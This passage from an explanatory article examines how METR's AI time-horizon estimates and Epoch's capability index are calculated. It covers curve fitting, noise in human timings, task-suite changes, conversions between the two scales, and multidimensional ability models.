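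### How well the new curve predicts

A flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line, so a better fit alone would prove little. Nguyen and Fithian therefore used cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this with each of the other groups as the test. They kept each family in a single group so that a model couldn't predict well merely because it had been fitted to a smaller version of the same puzzle.

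Four scores measured the accuracy of the predictions. Two, the log score and the Brier score, assess the predicted probabilities of success over the whole range of task lengths. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The 50% score penalizes both equally. The 80% score penalizes the failures four times as heavily, because an AI should rarely fail on tasks shorter than its 80% horizon.

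Each score was calculated with three ways of weighting the tasks, which makes 12 measures. The straight-line baseline was a version of METR's usual formula in which all AIs share one steepness. It is a stronger baseline than the usual formula, which it beat on 11 of the 12 measures. Both of the new models had better average scores than this baseline on all 12.

The improvement came largely from AIs of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most individual AIs, the difference in score was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the case for the spline depends on the pooled results. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the spline give almost the same success curves. The flat stretch therefore matters a good deal for reading the history of the trend or calibrating a conversion with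 old models, but it hardly changes the estimates for the best recent models in the data.

Nguyen and Fithian also suggest plotting an AI's chance of success at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, alongside its horizon. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks stay close together throughout the plot, so an AI whose horizon has just risen from 4 to 15 minutes is only slightly more likely than before to succeed at tasks of any given length. The horizon alone would not show how small this improvement is.

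### Ability scores with hours on the axis

In the same analysis, Nguyen and Fithian took the unitless abilities from their second model, multiplied them by one constant and added another. By an odd coincidence, the results matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, meaning that a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The horizons from their own model, which take the flat stretch into account, were further from METR's.

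METR's published horizons therefore behave like the scores of an index calculated on METR's tasks, expressed in hours. This is because an AI's ability estimate draws on its results on every task, from those that take seconds to those that take many hours, and a straight line describes that whole range well enough. The error comes in the last step, when METR reads a number of minutes off the line in the one region where the line is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons would not have matched the index scores if the curve had bent more.

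If an analyst plots the ECI against the logarithm of METR's horizons and finds a straight line, the result mainly shows that the two collections of tests space the AIs in a similar way. It does not prove that index points correspond to fixed multiples of human time. METR's method assumes from the outset a straight line between difficulty and log time, so its horizons would line up with another measure of ability even if the minutes were wrong.

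The ECI covers much more than software, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its level of programming will have a higher ECI than its time horizon would suggest. Epoch's index for software engineering should in principle be a better basis for conversion than the ECI.

There is some evidence that the two scales move together. If they are linearly related, a change in the pace of progress should appear on both at the same date, and *METR Time Horizons* finds that both began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This may be weak confirmation, because both measures use self-contained tasks with checkable answers. A training method that especially helps with such tasks would speed up progress on both, whatever happened to other abilities.

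### A forecast for two models in February 2026

A forecaster tested the conversion in practice in February 2026, just after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex and before METR had measured either. The forecaster started with Epoch's data and method and added newer tests, including SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-2, because some recent models had results only on those. The refitted index covered ten benchmarks of agent work or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of METR's horizon from the index, using eight models from 2025 and giving the most capable twice the weight of the least capable.

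The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it predicted a 50% horizon close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers. For Opus 4.6, it predicted far more than their average guess of 7.9 hours. That gap depended largely on Opus 4.6's high score on ARC-AGI-2, which then had the highest difficulty rating in the index. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only test both models had taken, GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (65% to 63%).

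Within weeks, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. After the forecaster added Gemini to the index, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro rose. Opus 4.6's best result then counted for much less, and it dropped slightly below Codex, although neither model had taken a new test. Gemini's estimated time horizon was 11 hours. The older models' estimates changed because the index estimates difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR's difficulty estimates would have stayed the same.

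METR later estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The first version of the forecast had ranked the two models in the right order, but the revision, which used more data, reversed that order.

The forecaster had adjusted the first predictions by hand, to 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 hours for Codex, suspecting that both companies had published mainly their best results. Anthropic's models had also tended to fall below the regression line and OpenAI's above it, but the pattern didn't hold this time. Opus did better than the adjusted prediction and Codex did worse.

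Each adjusted guess missed METR's central estimate by a factor of about 1.4, or half a doubling. That is respectable for a calculation that needs no human timing and no new runs, especially given how wide METR's own interval for Opus 4.6 is. Lee reports that David Rein of METR warned at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Because both the converted estimates and METR's measurements are so noisy, a conversion can roughly predict a new model's time horizon but can't reliably rank two models released together.

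### Five points per doubling

The best-known conversion, which Naam's comparison uses, is that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points, so k is about 5 in the notation above. This rule of thumb is based on the models METR has measured.

Combined with the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, the rule gives a doubling time. Dividing 14 by 5 gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The horizon then grows about sevenfold a year, since 2^2.8 is 7.0. The outcome is quite sensitive to k:

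| ECI points per doubling | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 months | 11-fold |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| 6 | 2.3 | 5.1 months | 5-fold |

METR's own figure for TH2 is a doubling every 3.6 months, which at 14 points a year would require 4.2 points per doubling. The two estimates, 4.3 and 3.6 months, are close enough to suggest that the scales agree about the recent pace, but they can't be compared more closely. The rule describes 80% horizons on METR's earlier tasks, whereas METR usually quotes its trend for the 50% horizon, and TH2 includes longer tasks with estimated human completion times. The 14 points a year is also an average since September 2024, and METR's trend may not cover the same models or dates. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

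Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives a rough check. GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.7 and GPT-5 has one of 150, a difference of 24.3 points. Lee gives their 50% horizons as 4 minutes and 3 hours, a 45-fold rise, or 5.5 doublings. This works out to 4.4 points per doubling.

However, GPT-4's horizon is in the flat stretch, where the data only weakly constrain its length in minutes. The same calculation would give 3.7 points per doubling if the horizon were really 2 minutes, and 6.8 if it were 15. Any rule calibrated on models of that generation has the same uncertainty. Using only models with horizons above half an hour would avoid the problem, but would leave fewer models and a narrower range of scores for estimating k.

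The rule is more reliable for estimating growth in time horizons than for estimating a particular model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human times in METR's calculation to reflect their uncertainty. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At five points per doubling, that is six ECI points, or about five months of progress. Similarly, in early 2026, horizons based on the WeirdML benchmark doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate at the time, but were almost four times as long.

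### Beyond the longest tasks

A formula that turns ECI points into hours works for any score, so an analyst can enter an ECI of 200 and get an answer in years, although nobody has observed how difficult such long tasks are for AI. The highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The nine hours Naam infers for OpenAI's model is a fairly short extrapolation from there, at a little over one doubling, or about six points by the rule.

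Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal index that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, while the longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours. The estimate also needs its own calibration, since five points on the AECI need not equal five points on the ECI.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the present suite. Difficulty could plausibly level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or climb faster. A 200-hour job may be only slightly harder than a 20-hour job if it consists of separate parts that the agent can test before moving on, but much harder if it depends on learning from early mistakes over many weeks.

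The horizon implied by a score depends heavily on how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. If a model has a horizon of 16 hours and its successor scores ten points higher, the successor's horizon is 64 hours at five points per doubling. If longer tasks get harder twice as fast, so that each doubling corresponds to ten points, it is 32 hours, or four working days. If they get harder half as fast, at 2.5 points per doubling, it is 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. Data from shorter tasks can't show which of these rates is right.

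To justify the extrapolation, researchers would first need tasks in the new range that skilled people have completed under timed conditions. Estimated lengths, like those of the long tasks added in TH2, are less useful because estimators may judge harder-looking tasks to be longer, which would build in some of the relationship that the test is supposed to find.

Several AIs would also have to succeed on some of these tasks and fail on others, since researchers learn only that a task is very difficult if every AI fails it. Researchers could then estimate each task's difficulty from the AIs' results and plot it against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian did. Refitting METR's usual curve would not be enough, because that curve is straight by assumption and would hide a bend. The index also needs benchmarks at the same level that the best models have not yet saturated, or the number of index points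 going into the formula will be doubtful.

Even if the line stayed straight, it would justify the conversion only for similar kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues later found that human time poorly predicted success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such areas an index can still rank models, but there is no reliable way to convert its points into hours. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the best anchor for robotics may be something other than human time.

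## How far time horizons move when the statistics change

The spline is one of several defensible changes to METR's calculation. A time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite, whose working times define the tasks' lengths, and what success rate the analyst picks. METR's published intervals cover only part of this variation, because METR computes them by resampling tasks and runs while keeping the shape of the curve and the recorded length of every task fixed.

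In a note of March 20, 2026, METR changed these choices one at a time and recalculated the horizons. Most of the note's examples use Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the chart. That model's horizon is unusually sensitive to assumptions because few tasks were too hard for it.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

The note followed the correction of a mistake. Until March 3, METR's software didn't look for the curve that best fits an agent's results. It looked for the curve that maximized

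10 × (fit to the results) − β²

where β is the curve's steepness. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and use it to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. This one pulled β towards zero for no good reason and made every curve slightly too flat. METR's fix was to change the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

For a strong model, a flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of two-hour tasks, and the data fix the curve at that point but not its steepness.

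| Steepness β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 0.8 | 5 hours 46 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 0.6 | 8 hours 13 minutes | 49 minutes |

For tasks longer than two hours, the flatter curve falls slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. For tasks shorter than two hours, it rises slowly as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 80% only at a shorter task length. Most tasks lie beyond a weak model's horizon, and flattening the curve then tends to shorten the 50% horizon rather than lengthen it. The METR correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It also raised the 80% horizons, mostly for earlier models.

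### Failures on very easy tasks

Even without the penalty, a few unexpected failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, a logistic curve gives an agent a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task. Real agents fail such tasks more often than that. The fitting method weighs each outcome by the logarithm of its predicted probability, so a failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% counts ten times as much as one with a predicted chance of 50%. The fit can reduce the weight of these failures by lowering β, which raises their predicted chance. At a β of 0.6 and the same horizon, the predicted chance of failing the one-minute task is 1.9%.

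To measure the effect, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on these short tasks therefore add about three hours to its 50% horizon. The change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. It made little difference to the 50% horizons of other models.

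Getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, which is awkward for a measure of ability. METR (2026) pointed this out in a January note on the method's limitations, written by one of the original paper's main authors. It can happen because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the short and long tasks separately.

### Why one slope for all models predicted best

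METR tried 11 other ways to relate success to task length. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Another uses a survival curve from medical statistics and treats an agent's failure as a death. Several use no fixed formula and follow the average success rate at each length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

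METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the missing results. The best predictions came from logistic curves with one slope shared by all models. Models may differ in how quickly they get worse on longer tasks, but a couple of hundred tasks are too few to estimate each model's slope well. Separate slopes are affected by accidents, such as a handful of failures on easy tasks, that don't recur on new ones. The more strongly METR pulled the slopes towards their average, the better the predictions became.

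With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, as calculated from the percentage changes METR published. Their ratio is about five, similar to that of 2025 models. The ratio of ten under METR's usual method, which made Opus 4.6 look unusually unreliable for its ability, may therefore be largely noise.

### Private tasks only

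Witkin suspects that models have memorised some of the answers. METR checked this by recalculating the horizons without the 34 tasks in TH1.1 whose instructions and solutions are public. The excluded tasks were one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks.

Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Memorised public solutions therefore can't explain much of the trend in 50% horizons. The 80% horizons moved more, and those of most recent models fell.

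Opus 4.6 is the exception, with a 50% horizon that dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. On four of RE-Bench's machine learning problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench material.

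METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is also very good at other optimisation tasks. If so, the longer horizon is no less correct than the shorter one. A handful of problems can move the result by nearly five hours because each counts as an eight-hour task, and the suite has few others of that length.

### Noise in the task lengths

METR's formula treats every task length as exact. METR compared different people's times on the same task to see how wrong the lengths might be. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. By the same calculation, 80% of averages of three timings fall within a factor of 1.8.

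According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Errors in recorded task times can bias the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times were overestimated, so as a group these tasks are shorter on average than recorded. An agent that solves them gets too much credit, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The 80% horizon tends to be too short because it is more sensitive to long tasks recorded as short, and an agent that fails one of these seems to have failed an easy task.

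METR first tested the effect of capping every task's length at eight hours. The cap reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some still exceeded eight hours, so the long horizons don't depend on a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths.

The second check used a simulation method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR couldn't remove the errors from the recorded lengths, so it added more. It multiplied the lengths by extra random errors and recalculated the horizons, 200 times at each level of noise. In the trend it fitted for Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthens the 50% horizon by a little over half. The method assumes that removing the existing noise would shorten the horizon by the same factor, which takes it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

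That last step goes beyond the data, since METR can observe only what happens when it adds noise. In the simulations, the effect of extra noise ranged from none to a 150% increase. METR roughly estimates that correcting for noise would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The correction hardly affects models before Opus 4.5.

METR also combined the choices for Opus 4.6. The figures in the second column below are partly recalculated from its published percentage changes.

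| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes (METR's method) | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Separate slopes, 99.5% cap | about 11 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Survival curve | about 11 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Shared slope | about 8 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The curves' estimates differ by up to four hours before the noise correction and by about one hour after it. The choice of curve may therefore matter less than it first appears, and because its effect overlaps with that of noise, the two effects can't simply be added. Combining the private tasks with the noise correction cuts the horizon by more than half, to just above the lower end of METR's 5-to-66-hour interval for Opus 4.6. That reduction is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, an analyst who made all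 the cautious choices would see a 12-hour horizon about five months later than METR did.

### Why 50%, and why not 99%

A run gives the most information about an agent's horizon when its result is hardest to predict. For a logistic curve, the information from one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%, so one task near the 50% point provides as much information as about 25 near the 99% point. The 80% horizon also depends more on the curve's slope than the 50% horizon does, and the slope is hard to estimate. For Opus 4.6, METR found that reasonable curves give horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%.

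The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. When Kwa and colleagues used graded scores directly instead of converting them to passes and failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They kept the pass mark because, on most tasks, averaging half of the available points is easier than matching human performance half the time.

Gary Marcus's objection that the chart doesn't address reliability also stems from the low standard of 50%. In May 2026, when commentators worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, Marcus replied that the existing tasks left plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95% success. He was right about 80%, since Mythos Preview's horizon at that level was about four hours, well within the suite's range.

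METR calculates its 80% horizons from the same two numbers, h and β, as its 50% horizons. If all models had the same β, the two trends would match automatically. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. This is weak support, since the similarity mainly shows that β hasn't changed much over time. It provides little evidence about rare failures, which a logistic curve describes badly.

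Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, according to METR's January note. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of 300 tasks, but most sets of 20 would contain no failures. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

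The note agrees with Marcus that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR has a good reason for not reporting a 99% time horizon, but this leaves people with that kind of work without a measurement.

### Whose hours they are

METR recruited its human participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin considers this the chart's most serious flaw. The HCAST timings come from 140 people who made 563 attempts, which left about three successful timings per task in the time-horizon paper. Witkin argues that one cannot generalise from three acquaintances of METR to software engineers as a whole.

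Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work. But the bonuses Witkin describes reward speed. Everyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got an additional bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. Suppose someone on $75 an hour takes a task that averages four hours. Finishing first in two hours earns $600, or $300 an hour. Succeeding in eight hours without being the fastest earns $750, or $94 an hour, so anyone with other paid work available would do better to hurry.

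The criticism of the sample is stronger, but it doesn't imply that the horizons are too long. If METR's contacts work faster than typical engineers, the recorded task times are too short for a typical engineer, and so are the horizons. Engineers at leading AI companies would probably be faster still, as METR acknowledges. The horizons would be shorter if measured in their hours, so the hours only have a definite meaning for people like those METR timed.

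Another problem is that METR leaves failed human attempts out of the task lengths. Only 286 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, out of a total that Kwa and colleagues give as 558 in one place and about 460 in another. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes them 1 to 100 hours. METR would record about the same length for both, because it paid for at most eight hours and would see only the quick successes.

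Statisticians can also use failed attempts, since someone giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In the reanalysis of November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's simulations for Opus 4.6 suggest that correcting for noise lowers its horizon by 25 to 40%. If the two effects simply multiplied, the net change would be between a 23% reduction and a 10% increase. METR's note mostly examines choices that shorten recent horizons, so it gives a one-sided impression of the likely error.

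### Judging models by the human success rate

METR generally plays down its human participants' own time horizon of about 1.5 hours, because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human results are a better standard than a fixed 50% success rate. It proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than people, which is where the two success curves cross. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period, and the trend suggests that AI would reach human level in 2026 or 2027.

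The idea is reasonable, because people also fail more often on longer tasks, but when the two curves have similar slopes, a small change in either slope can move the crossing point a long way. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, and people have a horizon of 1.5 hours. If the human curve has a β of 0.3, the curves cross at 96 hours. With 0.4 they cross at about 770 hours, and with 0.5 at about 390,000.

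*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* concedes that these horizons are quite sensitive to the human data. It argues that a stronger human baseline moves the date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. That date may be more stable than the horizons, but it still depends on data from people whom METR's pay scheme encouraged to give up.

### Why the trend survives errors in the timings

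ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. This made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider, but the doubling time stayed within 10% of the original. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR's separate estimate in March of the spread between people corresponds to a similar factor, about 2.2.

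An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, and one that grows with task length changes it only slightly over a long period. The task lengths behind the long-run trend span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really take twice as long as recorded and the shortest are recorded correctly, the range is 14.3 doublings and the doubling time is 7% shorter.

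The same error matters far more over a short period. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 60 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). A twofold error affecting only the longer tasks could change that to 1.4 or 3.4 doublings. According to METR's January note, Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this problem. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

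ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that can't be tested with the public data. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short compared with those of easy tasks, and the horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### New tasks, steeper trend

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which served as an unplanned test of its method. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so the two suites had 155 tasks in common. METR's horizons below predate the March correction.

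| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on TH1 and 61 times as long on TH1.1. The two models were released 29 months apart, so the implied doubling time fell from 6.2 months to 4.9, although neither model changed. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and across those since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

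Most of the new horizons lie within the old confidence intervals, as does the new doubling time since 2023. The exception in the table is the later version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the old interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two thirds of TH1.1 came from TH1. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it attributes to updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. GPT-4's estimates were also especially sensitive to changes, because they lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty.

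The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this comparison is partly circular. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, and used the old estimates for these models in both trends.

Changing the kind of work has a much larger effect than changing the tasks within software. The January note by METR reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter. The method fails altogether for some work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours needed, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The note's author doesn't know why.

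### Running out of long tasks

An agent's estimated horizon depends mostly on tasks of about that length, and there have always been few of them. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *how to game the metr plot*. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the long-run trend is also based on six years of earlier models, and that other data sets give similar results. This evidence doesn't make the individual estimates for 2025 more reliable.

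TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the intervals were wide again for the next models.

METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite took 16 hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval comes from extending the curve. Resampling the tasks at random can't test whether the curve is accurate in that range, because every sample contains only tasks from the suite. TH2 addresses this with much longer tasks, but most estimates up to Mythos Preview come from the older suites.

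### A small effect from the scaffold

The scaffold has mattered much less for time horizons than for ARC-AGI-3. When METR introduced the new tasks, it also switched the software that runs its agents from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. On the new suite, METR compared three models, and their horizons differed by no more than three minutes between the two scaffolds. METR has also tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds.

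Some older horizons may still be a little low. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the performance of each of two models, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the others with at most minor changes to the set-up. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so the team could have let the agents use much more computation on each task.

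### What is firm and what would narrow the intervals

The rapid exponential growth since 2019 is the most robust result. It holds despite changes of curve, noise in the timings and the removal of public tasks, because their effects are far smaller than the several thousandfold rise in the horizons. The horizon estimate for any one model is accurate to within about a factor of two in either direction, and less accurate near the top of the task suite. In its January note, METR therefore sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% horizons, and the doubling time over the last two or three years depends noticeably on the choice of tasks.

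Forecasts are even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends to TH1.1 and finds that they match the data equally well but produce very different forecasts. Better statistics can't show which trend is right without results from later models.

Adding more tasks near and above the best models' horizons would narrow the intervals most. Chance error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent tasks, so halving an interval takes about four times as many tasks. Ten variants of one puzzle would hardly help, because models tend to pass or fail them together. The new tasks also need measured human completion times, which METR had for only five of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1.

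To improve the timings, METR could assign people to tasks at random within their field, so that the strongest don't end up with the hardest tasks. It could also have several people work on each task under a scheme that doesn't reward giving up, and record how long those who failed spent trying. Running a fixed set of tasks on every new model would separate changes in the models from changes in the suite. Without any new experiments, METR could release the data that ErnestScribbler has asked for, to check whether stronger people were timed on the harder tasks.

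## How far an index depends on its benchmarks

Like METR's time horizons, ECI scores change when the tests behind them change. An index also rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability across all subjects, which METR largely avoids by keeping to software tasks. If models have several separate abilities, the index combines them, and the choice of benchmarks determines how much each ability counts.

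### One large component and one small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checks this assumption using principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The points would form a round cloud if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, and a line if all the scores rose and fell together. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread. Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the difference between models it captures.

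If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For 20 tests, that share is 5% if they are uncorrelated and 52.5% if they correlate at 0.5.

In Epoch's data, the first component captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30 for the 12 most important benchmarks, so a model that ranks high on this component tends to do well across the benchmarks. When Epoch compared the components with those of random data, the second was borderline statistically significant and the rest looked like noise.

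The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weights to VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, which explains the name "Claudiness".

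Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in the errors of their equation. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. By May 2026, Epoch AI still found Claude models ahead of their general ECI in software engineering. In mathematics, however, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI, so a developer can evidently change its models' relative strengths and weaknesses.

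The first component's share may be somewhat too high because many scores were missing. Epoch kept models with at least eight scores and estimated the missing ones from the most similar models in the data, which can make a model look more typical than it is.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, but an index would be far more valuable in the deep one because it would also predict performance on tasks nobody had trained for. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents did not by itself make Claude exceptional at advanced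 mathematics.

### Puzzles that people find easy

The single scale fails when the comparison includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do about as well as chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. In the ECI's equation, the more capable test-taker must have the higher expected score on every benchmark, so the equation can't fit the results when a person beats a model on ARC-AGI and the model beats that person on GPQA. Adjusting the benchmarks' difficulties doesn't help, because each benchmark's difficulty is the same for both test-takers.

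In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch published a version of the index with four abilities instead of one. They used Epoch's Bayesian approach and added nine groups of people to the data, from average humans to committees of experts. Their equation is:

expected score = g + (1 − g)·σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + k₃θ₃ + k₄θ₄ − d)

In this multidimensional item response model, the θs are a test-taker's four abilities, and the ks, called loadings, measure how much the benchmark relies on each. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Because the equation adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

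| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual physics) | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
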